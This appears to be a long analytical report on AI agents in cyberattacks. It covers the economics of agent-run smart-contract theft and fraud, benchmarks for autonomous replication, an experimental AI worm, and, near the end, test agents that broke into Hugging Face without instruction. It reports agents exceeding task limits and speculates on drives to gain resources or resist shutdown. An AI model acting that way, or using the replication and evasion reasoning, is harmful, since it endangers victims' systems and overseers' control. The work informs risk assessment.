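The tools are also noisy. Google's analysts say they "trade stealth for velocity". The FBI agrees that ARTEX's traffic may set off alarms, but warns that defenders may not have time to respond. If an alarm goes off overnight, the attacker could gain administrator rights hours before any employee sees it.

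Many of the exploits that language models write don't work. Help Net Security reported that after the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online. This shows writing a convincing exploit is much easier than writing a working one. But failed exploits barely slow attackers down, since an agent can test one and move on, while defenders have to check each published exploit in case it works.

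Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, including NorForge, Gambit, CrowdStrike, Huntress, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic also benefits when people think its models are powerful. These interests are a good reason to distrust phrases such as Google's "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". They are a less convincing explanation for why the companies' reports have changed, because the companies had the same products to sell when their reports were calmer. Earlier in 2026, Google found that state-backed hackers had not yet achieved a "paradigm shift" with AI, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. In March, Google's incident-response unit Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 a year in which "breaches were the direct result of AI", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's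 guidebook*. By November, Google was describing a paradigm shift. There is also evidence from sources with no security product to advertise: the FBI's alert, the arrests in South Korea, and SharkNinja's confirmation that hackers had reached one of its sites.

### Who gets seen

Investigators mostly see attackers who make mistakes or use a monitored service. The operators of exploit_agent and Cairn left their systems open to the internet. OALABS found the beginner's agent sessions on a hacked server. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's model, but it would not have seen a group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

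Even a company's study of its own users can miss some attackers. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking. It chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because it had enough detail about what they did, so attackers who revealed little of their plans to the model are less likely to appear in the results.

Nobody knows what proportion of malicious Cairn operators leave their control panels open. If half do, the two dozen that Fagerland found imply a total of about 48. If only one in 20 does, the total would be about 480. Counting open panels can also overstate malicious use. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, but IBTimes UK notes that some of them may belong to legitimate testers.

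This bias probably makes agents look clumsier than they are in skilled hands. An operator who leaves a server open is also likely to be careless about noise, so the visible attacks may be noisier than the hidden ones. The cases therefore set a minimum for what attackers can do with agents. Not every hidden operator is an expert, though, and many may be people whose attacks failed.

The record also can't show what share of all break-ins involve agents. Fagerland knew agents had done the work because he could read their records. A victim usually has only the traffic that reached its own systems, and may not be able to tell whether an agent, an ordinary script or a person sent it. When Amazon's decoy systems captured records from ARTEX agents hunting for keys to AI services, the company could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Mandiant's calmer judgement in March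 is useful because its staff investigate break-ins for the victims and don't depend on finding an attacker's open server. But that judgement covered 2025, before ARTEX's release.

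## Could an agent steal enough money to matter?

Agents have broken into many systems since 2025, but there is much less evidence that their operators made money. On average, an attempted theft pays if

$$p \times v \times (1 - k) > a$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $v$ is the haul from a successful theft, $k$ is the share lost in cashing out (turning the haul into usable money) and $a$ is the cost of trying.

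The Cairn operator spent an estimated $5,000 on about 1,200 online shops and got into about 100, so $p \approx 1/12$ and $a \approx \$4.17$. If cashing out cost half of every haul ($k = 0.5$), each break-in would have to yield $4.17 / (1/12 \times 0.5) \approx \$100$ to break even. That looks easy to exceed, but these figures cover only the cost of getting in, and nobody has shown that this operator earned anything.

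The $5,000 also leaves out the cost of building the tools. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) put the cost of developing an automated phishing system at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. If the Cairn operator had also spent that much, they would have had to steal about $420 per break-in to break even. Free platforms such as Cairn remove most of this cost.

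### Why the usual example is cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that it would suit an agent because anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can hold it, and software can generate the keys. The agent needs no bank account or proof of identity, and no bank can halt or reverse its payments. People have already given agents cryptocurrency to manage. One agent, Terminal of Truths, stole nothing but promoted a token it held until its holdings were worth over $1 million.

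Much of this money sits in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold funds and move them according to fixed rules. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a smart contract can take money directly, whereas patient records stolen through the dental practice's booking site bring in nothing until someone pays for them. Smart contracts are also useful for testing agents, because researchers can copy a blockchain into a closed simulator, let an agent attack the copy and measure the theft in dollars.

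### Simulated thefts from contracts with known flaws

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, an agent that reads a smart contract, writes an attack, runs it in a simulator and revises it based on the result, with up to five attempts per run. Gervais and Zhou tested six models, with two runs per model on each of 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the contracts, and the best runs took a combined $9.33 million in simulated money. The 432 runs cost $335 in total in model fees.

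Comparing the $9.33 million with the $335 makes theft look much easier than it is, because someone had already picked out contracts with a flaw worth exploiting. One of the 26 thefts also accounted for 92% of the money. The median theft was worth about $6,300, and five brought in almost nothing.

A thief who doesn't know which contracts have flaws has to scan many sound ones. Gervais and Zhou assume that one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw, that a scan costs $3 and that one equally capable rival reaches the flaw first half the time. The chance that a scan leads to a theft is then $p = 0.001/2 = 0.0005$. If nothing is lost in cashing out, the thief breaks even at an average haul of $3/0.0005 = \$6{,}000$.

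That estimate is optimistic for the thief because it assumes that one of the two always finds the flaw. A1's best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, failed in 46% of its runs. If the rival missed the same flaws, the break-even haul would rise to about $11,000, or $22,000 if the thief lost half of it in cashing out. A1's hauls still averaged more than that, even without the largest one. But they came from a catalogue of known thefts, which probably leaves out many contracts that hold little money.

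Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a larger test, SCONE-bench, in a project for Anthropic and published it in December 2025. It uses 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to attack each one in a simulator. With up to eight tries per contract, ten models together exploited 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

Some of the models may have read about those thefts in training. But Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still exploited 19 (56%) of the contracts that were hacked after the models' training data ended, taking up to $4.6 million. Xiao, Killian and colleagues report that the amount models took from these newer contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

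The doubling rate is shaky because two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. A single problem supplied $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million total, so a model's position on the trend line depends heavily on whether it solves one or two high-value targets. But the results on that problem also show a real difference in skill. GPT-5 took only $1.12 million from it, while Opus 4.5 took more by also attacking everything else the same flaw affected.

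### A search that barely covered its costs

The study's most useful result on self-funding comes from a separate test on 3 October 2025, when the team ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each agent had one try per contract, and each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulated takings. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in model fees.

The profit was therefore $218, about 6% of the search's cost. In the break-even rule, $p$ was 2 in 2,849, $v$ averaged $1,847 and $a$ was $1.22, so the search pays only if $k$ is below $1 - 3{,}476/3{,}694 \approx 5.9\%$. If cashing out had cost half the stolen money, the agent would have lost about $1,600.

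An earlier search could have been much more profitable. One of the two contracts held enough to yield nearly $19,000 in June, but only about $2,500 by October. The team also used simple filters to choose its targets, and a thief with a better way of spotting weak contracts would waste less money on sound ones. The number of tokens that Claude models needed for a successful exploit also fell by about two-thirds in six months. If the cost of the whole search fell at that rate and the amount stolen stayed the same, the search would be profitable even if the thief lost half the money.

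But the takings might not stay the same. The 2,849 contracts were all that passed the team's filters, out of 9.4 million deployed on one blockchain over six months. The filters required, among other things, public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. An agent that spent ten times as much on the same kind of target could not expect to take ten times the money. It would have to move to other blockchains, find flaws that these models missed, or wait for people to deploy more faulty contracts.

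By late 2025, an agent in a simulator could steal roughly enough to cover its search costs, and a small change in either direction would have determined whether it made a profit. The study supports the claim that self-funding theft was becoming possible. It does not show that stealing millions would be easy, although the $4.6 million figure gives that impression.

### Agents that found the flaw but not the money

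A third set of tests, EVMbench, appeared in February 2026. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, to test how well agents find, repair and exploit flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier. The exploitation score is based on the share of the target funds that an agent drains, so it can't be converted into an income.

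EVMbench draws most of its smart-contract flaws from competitions in which people review code for prizes. OpenAI acknowledges that widely used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found at least four flaws in the set that were labeled "high severity" but could not be exploited in practice.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then tested agents on 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, all more recent than the models. The best agent found 65% of the flaws. But when five agents each had six hours per contract to exploit the flaw for profit, all 110 attempts failed.

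This seems to contradict SCONE-bench, where the older Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts robbed after its training data ended. Starting capital probably explains part of the difference. SCONE-bench gives each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency, which would be worth billions of dollars if the currency were Ether. A1 also gives its agent large reserves. Peng and colleagues instead made agents obtain the tokens they needed. Real thieves often do this with a flash loan, which they borrow and repay within a single transaction, but the agents struggled to combine the loan with the other steps.

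SCONE-bench also allowed eight tries, and some of its thefts happened before the models' release, so a little information about them may have leaked into training. But a score of zero looks suspiciously low when nearly every agent could spot six of the flaws. Some feature of the test may have blocked attacks that would have worked elsewhere. The experiments also ended in early March 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so the result is weak evidence about what the best models can do now.

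There is one hint of AI help in a large theft of this kind. In November 2025, a thief used a rounding error to take over $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) reports that the security company Halborn found signs that the thief used a language model as an assistant. Even if Halborn is right, this would not show that an agent can find and rob a contract alone.

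### Fraud as another source of income

An agent could also trick people into sending money. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to pay the wrong account. The dental practice's office manager might receive an email saying that the supplier of dental crowns has changed banks.

METR has estimated that agents with 5% of the market for this kind of email fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022) cites 19,954 reports to the FBI's complaint centre in 2021, with losses of over $2.4 billion. As a rough check, 5% of that is about $120 million, slightly less than METR's estimate. Unreported losses and victims in other countries would raise the total, so METR's estimate is plausible as a measure of the size of the market.

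But the 5% is an assumption, and it is unclear whether agents could win that share. The average loss in the 2021 reports was about $120,000, so an agent operation would need about 1,000 frauds of that size a year to reach it. The agents would also compete with experienced gangs, many of which can use the same models.

Running the agents would probably be cheap. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested agents that talk to victims by phone and carry out tasks such as a bank transfer, which took 26 actions. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam, so a thief who lost half of every haul would break even by stealing $1.50 each time. Some attempts failed because of errors such as writing down a password wrongly, so the 36% is better evidence of whether the agents could operate the websites than of how many real people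 would believe them.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that the immediate danger in email fraud is scale and credibility. An agent can read about a company's business, job openings and suppliers on the web, then use those details to write a believable message. This makes small firms worth targeting individually. Before, the research might have taken a criminal more time than the likely payment justified.

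Cheap labour also weakens scam-baiting, a defence in which volunteers pretend to be victims to waste fraudsters' time, sometimes for weeks. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* automated the practice, and scammers answered 15% of the replies it sent to known scam emails. The tactic works because a person can handle only so many conversations, but an agent could keep thousands going at a small cost per message.

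The proceeds of fraud are harder to cash out than money stolen from smart contracts, though. The victim's payment usually goes to a bank, which has to identify its customers and can freeze an account. An agent would need accounts in other people's names, or people willing to receive the money and pass it on. Those people take a cut and may keep all of it. A value of $k$ that would be pessimistic for a small theft from a smart contract could be realistic for fraud.

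### Keeping the money

Large cryptocurrency thefts show roughly how much money is available to steal and how much of it thieves can lose. According to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026), thieves stole $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea.

On 30 October 2026, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, confirmed a bigger theft. It put the impact at about $6.3 billion and said that intruders seemed to have got in through an engineer's laptop. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs linked the theft "with high confidence" to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, but the authorities have not confirmed who did it. Neither theft is evidence of what an agent could do alone.

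Binance reported that it and its partners had frozen about $3 billion, or 48% of the total. Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) reports that Tether froze about $1.6 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Both companies issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen. That is true of Bitcoin and Ether, but stablecoin issuers can block their coins. Someone also has to notice a theft before the money can be frozen. Tether's chief executive responded to the largest theft on record, but a $2,500 theft from an obscure contract might get no response, so thieves who take small amounts may keep a larger share.

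Tracing makes stolen money harder to spend even when nobody can freeze it. Every transfer stays on the public ledger, and investigators can follow funds through services meant to hide their path. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) reports that the investigator ZachXBT followed money from Binance and from another hacked exchange, Bitget, to the same address. An exchange can refuse money from a traced address even if investigators don't know who controls it. Marino and Juels note that controls work mainly where cryptocurrency becomes ordinary money or goods, and that thieves can look for exchanges with lax checks. Arrest may deter an agent less than a person, but the agent still needs somebody to accept its money.

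Rivals can empty a contract first. Other people soon acted on both flaws that the agents found in the SCONE-bench search. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money from one contract while the team was still arranging to do so, and four days after the agents found the flaw in the other, a thief took about $1,000 from it. Under Gervais and Zhou's assumptions, the break-even haul would rise from $6,000 to $30,000 if ten equally capable thieves raced for each flaw. Cheaper and better models don't obviously help any one thief, since they also bring in more competitors.

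Owners can remove the easy targets too. Gervais and Zhou worry that attackers will outspend defenders, because an outsider who reports a flaw typically gets only 10% of the money at risk. That outsider breaks even when $60,000 is at risk, while an attacker breaks even at $6,000. But an owner has only one contract to check and could lose all the money in it, and can run the same scan for $3 before putting any money in. Many owners won't bother, and a contract already in use usually can't be changed, so old flaws will remain exploitable as long as the contract holds money.

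Stealing credentials and compromising devices may yield more money than exploiting flawed contracts. The National cites the security company CertiK as saying that the largest cryptocurrency breaches of 2026 came from these methods. The contract experiments leave such thefts out, so they may understate what an agent with general hacking skills could steal. But an exchange has security staff and reasons to watch its wallets closely, and agents are still weakest against defenders who respond. An agent that avoids those defenders is left with small contracts, which it can rob only once, or fraud, which it can try again each month as new invoices arrive.

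## Could stolen money or stolen machines keep copies of an agent running?

One successful invoice fraud a month could pay for at least one copy of a small model. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing power, cites a median price of about $3.39 an hour for the H100, a GPU common in data centres. Running one H100 continuously therefore costs about $570 a week. The $218 profit that agents made in the simulated search for faulty contracts would pay for about 64 hours. To spread, though, each copy would have to cover its own rent and also set up other copies before somebody shut it down.

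### The argument for replication

METR made this idea testable in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives the full definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The system must be able to obtain money and computing power, install copies of itself, adjust to failure and also improve itself. The money can come from ordinary freelance work as well as from crime.

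The definition doesn't require the agent to steal its own parameters from its developer, because someone else might already have leaked or stolen them. The team wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk in that case.

They worried mainly about scale. A population of agents outside human control could spend its income on more copies, faster computing or a better harness. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do a lot of harm if thousands of copies committed them. Testers would also find it much harder to establish what the system could not do, because they would have to consider years of running time and perhaps millions of copies.

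Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks meant to be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a language model on a rented server and running a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target and based its email on that person's work. The team concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that the tests couldn't rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

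METR returned to the argument in 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers how agents outside anyone's control might build up a large population. It found no decisive barrier, although the team disagreed about whether such agents could obtain computing power equal to 10,000 H100s. Even so, METR gave the ARA threshold lower priority. There is a reasonable case for this, because copying harms nobody until the copies do something else, and a model skilled enough to replicate could probably do serious damage sooner if used by a person who already has money and machines. But the threshold is still useful, because an agent that can't earn money, break into computers or recover from failure is unlikely to cause a disaster by itself. A clear failure on ARA tests is therefore reassuring about other dangers too.

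### When a population of copies grows

Suppose that each copy covers its own costs and funds $g$ new copies a week, while owners, cloud companies and police shut down a share $d$ of all copies. If $N_t$ copies are running this week, the number next week is

$$N_{t+1} = N_t(1 + g - d)$$

so the population grows only if $g$ is greater than $d$. With $g = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$ it grows by 10% a week, and ten copies become 10,000 in about 72 weeks. If defenders raise $d$ to 0.35, the population halves every 13 or 14 weeks. They don't have to find every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than the agents can replace them.

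A copy lasts $1/d$ weeks on average, so it sets up roughly $g/d$ new copies in its lifetime. That number has to be above one.

The calculation is more complicated when copies run on different kinds of machine. Suppose that each hijacked GPU machine leads to the takeover of 0.5 other GPU machines and two ordinary computers, and that each ordinary computer leads to the takeover of 0.5 other ordinary computers and 0.2 GPU machines. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone, because each machine leads to the takeover of only 0.5 others of its kind. But because each kind also leads to takeovers of the other, together they grow by about 13% per generation ($0.5 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.2} \approx 1.13$).

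*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example, also with invented numbers. The infection reproduces at a rate below one within each of two classes of agent, but feedback between the classes raises the combined rate to 1.092 per generation. Isolating the agents from outsiders and removing what the attack leaves behind cuts the rate to 0.381. At that rate, 1,000 infections would lead to about eight new ones in the fifth generation. The example shows why blocking the route between two kinds of machine can have a large effect, even if defenders can't fully protect either kind.

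### The price of renting

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid machines from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, at $5.97 per GPU-hour. Akash Network puts most single-GPU prices between $2 and $7.

| Price per GPU-hour | One H100 for a week | 10,000 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (low end of most list prices) | $336 | $175 million |
| $3.39 (median) | $570 | $297 million |
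| $5.97 (AWS, prepaid) | $1,003 | $523 million |

Agents might make $120 million a year from 5% of reported email fraud. That would rent about 4,000 H100s at the median price, or 2,000 if they lost half the money cashing out. To rent 10,000, they would need a larger share of the fraud market, or the market would have to be as big as one of METR's higher estimates. They would also have to find companies willing to supply that many GPUs to a customer nobody has met.

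A much smaller population of agents might still be hard to get rid of. Renting a hundred H100s costs about $3 million a year, roughly what 25 email frauds of the average size reported in 2021 would bring in. So the disagreement about 10,000 GPUs is about how powerful such a population could become. Its survival depends more on whether any company will rent to it, and how quickly those that do find out who their customer is.

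### Tests of the separate steps

AISI's RepliBench benchmark divides replication into 20 families of tasks. AISI tested seven leading models on it, and none could do everything that replication requires. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest variants.

In these scores, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A score of 50% could therefore mean a success rate of as little as 7% on a single try, since $1 - (1 - 0.067)^{10} \approx 0.5$. Allowing ten tries is reasonable for setting up a server, where a failed attempt has few consequences, but less so for persuading a stranger to send money, because the stranger may report the first attempt.

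The models did well where the task had a clear interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They had some success in talking simulated people into giving them money, but they failed completely at the kind of identity check that banks require. AISI concluded that agents would have serious trouble using the ordinary financial system without human help.

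The institute has since reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60%. But these tests measure separate steps, and an agent that usually succeeds at each step may still usually fail at the whole task. If an agent had to complete four steps in a row and succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time ($0.6^4 \approx 0.13$), unless it could retry the steps that failed.

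Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole copying step. They told 32 open-weight models, each in the same harness, to create a separate running copy of themselves on another device. Each agent had to transfer its parameters and code, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial succeeded only if the new copy answered requests. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials.

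Larger models succeeded more often. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in one of ten trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded in seven of ten. With so few trials, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Some systems also succeeded when the new device had too little disk space, missing software or a restricted network.

The result is less alarming than the title suggests, because the agents already had access to the new device. It was a container, a sealed-off environment on a server that the researchers owned. Nobody was trying to keep the agents out, and they didn't have to pay for the server. The experiment shows that models running on a personal computer can install a copy, but it doesn't test whether an agent could find somewhere to put it.

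### Stealing the computer instead of the money

An agent that steals computing power avoids several problems of stealing money. It doesn't have to cash anything out, so no intermediary takes a cut and no stablecoin issuer can freeze the proceeds. It also doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the owner of the account or machine already has. LLMjacking, the theft of access to language models, already works this way.

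IntuitionLabs lists an AWS machine with eight H100s at $47.757 an hour, so running one on a stolen account would cost the victim about $1,150 a day, or $34,000 a month. That expense makes the theft valuable but also conspicuous. A small company that normally pays a few hundred dollars a month would notice the bill, and the cloud company might notice the sudden increase well before then.

Criminals have tried to build an agent around LLMjacking. Researchers at the security company Symantec reported the agent on 21 October (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It searches the internet for exposed AI services and uses them for its reasoning, so the victims pay for the attacks. Its instructions allow up to 100,000 actions without human approval and include about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking in, stealing credentials and databases, and reinfecting systems that their owners have cleaned. It can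 also install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines.

This design covers a good part of ARA. The agent is meant to obtain computing power, earn money through mining and regain what it loses. But Symantec captured it with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The decoy recorded the agent's instructions but didn't run its tools, so the researchers learned what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether it worked. The techniques were also familiar, and the reported design doesn't include installing a copy of the model itself. An agent that reasons through a stolen account stops when the owner changes the password or the AI company cancels access, unless it has already found another account.

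### A worm that carried its own model

The most complete experiment so far is the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which a team led from the University of Toronto published in June 2026. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2017, the WannaCry worm locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, but it relied on a fixed set of flaws, so installing the right patch stopped it. The Toronto worm used an open-weight model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it.

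The team released the worm in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, a mix of Linux machines, Windows machines and small connected devices. Five of the machines had GPUs. The worm was designed to install a copy of the model on any GPU machine it took over. On other machines it installed only the harness, which sent its requests to a model running elsewhere.

The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, with no human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and installed working copies on 20.4 (62%). The team reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified, not by the 33 machines. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations.

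Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, a lower rate than these totals suggest. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made an error in executing it, such as misplacing a quotation mark. The worm made up for this through repeated attempts, since a machine that resisted one copy would later face another, which might try a different attack. This gives a population of agents an advantage over a single agent, as long as nobody reacts to the first failed attempt.

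The model also kept making errors when it installed the software that a new copy of itself needed, so the team wrote tools to handle most of the installation. With those tools, the worm installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it had exploited, though the model still had to solve problems that the tools couldn't handle. The team's help hardly matters for judging misuse, because a criminal could write similar tools, but it matters more for judging whether an agent could start replicating without help.

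The abstract describes the worm as running on stolen computing power, but in the 15 main runs every copy used a pool of GPUs that the team supplied. The team had only 30 GPUs and needed to run several networks at once. It tested separately whether the worm could take over GPU machines, and the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The experiments therefore demonstrate each step, but no single run combined them all. The team acknowledges that a worm starting from one GPU might have spread more slowly, because its copies would have had to share that GPU until they captured another.

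The network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone monitoring it. Matsuoka considers the experiment stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. The paper was still under peer review when it appeared, and the team withheld key details for safety, so outsiders can't yet repeat the work.

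The worm was also slow. It needed about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. The number of copies rose in a roughly straight line and then levelled off, whereas it would have grown faster and faster if each copy had produced new ones at a steady rate. Copies soon run out of easy targets in such a small network, so the curve is a poor guide to how fast the worm would spread through a larger one. The team expects better hardware and more efficient models to speed up the worm.

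### What would stop it?

Rohlf (2024), who had also criticised the early hacking experiments, called the likelihood of replication "extremely low in the short to medium term" in *AI Replication*, partly because he thought no existing model could exploit real systems well enough or earn enough money to keep itself running. His claim about exploiting real systems is out of date. The Cairn operator's agents broke into more than 100 companies' sites in under a month, and the Toronto worm did its hacking with a model small enough for a single GPU. Nobody has yet shown an agent earning enough to keep itself running, but Rohlf granted that an agent able to break into machines wouldn't need to buy computing power.

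His objection about hardware has held up better. A worm like WannaCry takes up a few megabytes and runs on almost any computer. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or around 20 when compressed. Sending 20 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 27 minutes, and the receiving machine needs a GPU with enough memory to run the model. Splitting the model across home computers gets around the memory limit but is extremely inefficient, as Steinhardt's calculation showed. The AI worm's two-tier design partly solves the hardware problem, since most machines need only the harness. But those machines depend on a GPU machine elsewhere, and they stop working if its owner disconnects it and they can't reach another.

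Rohlf also gave several reasons why ordinary worms became rarer after the 2000s. Software became harder to exploit, owners installed patches sooner, and defenders learned to detect outbreaks and work together to stop them. The internet became more varied, so a single flaw exposed fewer machines. Attackers also found a good exploit more useful for a quiet break-in than for a worm that would attract attention.

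Variety among machines protects much less against an agent that devises a separate attack for each one. Faster patching also helps less if the agent can learn from new advisories. On machines with the three flaws newer than its model, the Toronto worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The team had given it public exploit instructions for two of those flaws, so the result is more evidence of how quickly a worm can use other people's discoveries than of any ability to make its own.

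Detection remains a serious obstacle. Machines that nobody watches usually have little computing power, while a GPU machine is expensive and its owner probably wants to use it. The dental practice might not notice a hidden program for months, but it has no GPU to steal. A university laboratory would start looking for the cause if its experiments suddenly ran at half speed.

How much this matters depends on how long the owner of a hijacked GPU machine takes to remove the copy. Suppose it takes four weeks, perhaps until the bill arrives. For the number of copies to grow, the copy must take over more than one other GPU machine in that time. The Cairn operator's successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. At that pace, working one after another without failures, a copy could break into about 29 victims' systems in four weeks, so more than one victim in 29 would have to have a usable GPU.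 If the owner acted after three days, the copy could manage only three break-ins, and more than one victim in three would have to have a usable GPU. Attacking several targets at once would improve the copy's chances, and failed attempts would reduce them. On the Toronto network, one in every six or seven machines had a GPU, a far higher share than at most small businesses.

Another objection, common in online debates about AI safety, is that an agent running a modest model would probably lose the competition for work and GPUs. Everyone else can use the same models, and companies and governments have far more money to spend on computing. Few people make an easy living by reselling what a chatbot writes, for much the same reason. This is a good argument against a population of agents supporting itself by honest work and renting its machines. It is weaker against one that steals them, because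 a thief doesn't have to outbid anyone. But an agent that hijacked a valuable GPU would have to defend it against other hackers as well as the owner. The server behind exploit_agent, for example, held scripts for removing other hackers' back doors.

Removing every copy would be harder than removing one. The Toronto worm, for example, had no central server that police could seize. But its copies were very similar and didn't try to hide, so they left the same traces everywhere. A defender who recognised those traces on one machine could look for them on thousands. Matsuoka notes that isolating infected machines, dividing networks into separate zones, cancelling stolen credentials and installing patches would still block the worm's spread. A more careful attacker would make the copies harder to recognise, but nobody has tested how well that works, or how a population of copies fares against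 defenders who spend more than a week trying to remove it.

### Why open-weight models matter most here

Pan and colleagues used open-weight models because a copy built on a closed model would depend on servers that the developer can cut off. The Toronto team likewise avoided commercial services and concluded that even perfect controls by AI companies would not have stopped its worm.

The current models best at hacking are closed, which limits the danger for now. But in a later comparison, AISI found open-weight models only about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that gap had held despite Mythos Preview's jump in April, which AISI doesn't predict, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

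The gap may also be longer for models small enough for a worm to carry. The open-weight models closest to the leading closed ones tend to be very large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 of them, and in practice probably two machines with eight each. Renting those 16 GPUs costs about $9,100 a week at the median price, compared with $570 for a model that fits on one. The larger installation could serve many agents at once, but agents that depended on such installations could run in far fewer places and would lose much more each time one was discovered.

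A small model with a good harness is therefore the more plausible basis for a worm, and the Toronto results suggest that such a model is already capable enough on weakly defended networks. AISI's comparison doesn't show how quickly models of that size are catching up. If a model this small turns out to be too capable, its developer can take down the official download, but people who already have the parameters can keep running and sharing them.

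## Would an agent attack without being told to?

A person can download an open-weight model, build a harness around it and tell it to spread. Criminals and spies gave the orders in the break-ins of 2025 and 2026, and researchers released the Toronto worm. An agent that started an attack by itself would need some reason to do so. If agents can have one, the danger no longer depends only on how many people want to launch an attack. An attack could also start when a customer makes an ordinary request or an AI company tests its strongest model.

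In the summer of 2026, agents under test attacked outsiders without being told to. The mildest explanation is that the testers made mistakes, such as setting an impossible task or failing to say what was off limits. If so, clear instructions and a solvable task should stop the attacks. Another explanation is that the agents pursued their assigned task beyond its limits. In that case, we would expect them to take only what seems useful for the task. The most alarming explanation is that they have a drive to gain resources or survive. An agent with that drive would take money or computing power that its task didn't call for, or resist being switched off.

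### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the breach.

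OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one named flaw in a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that it ran the models with reduced safeguards.

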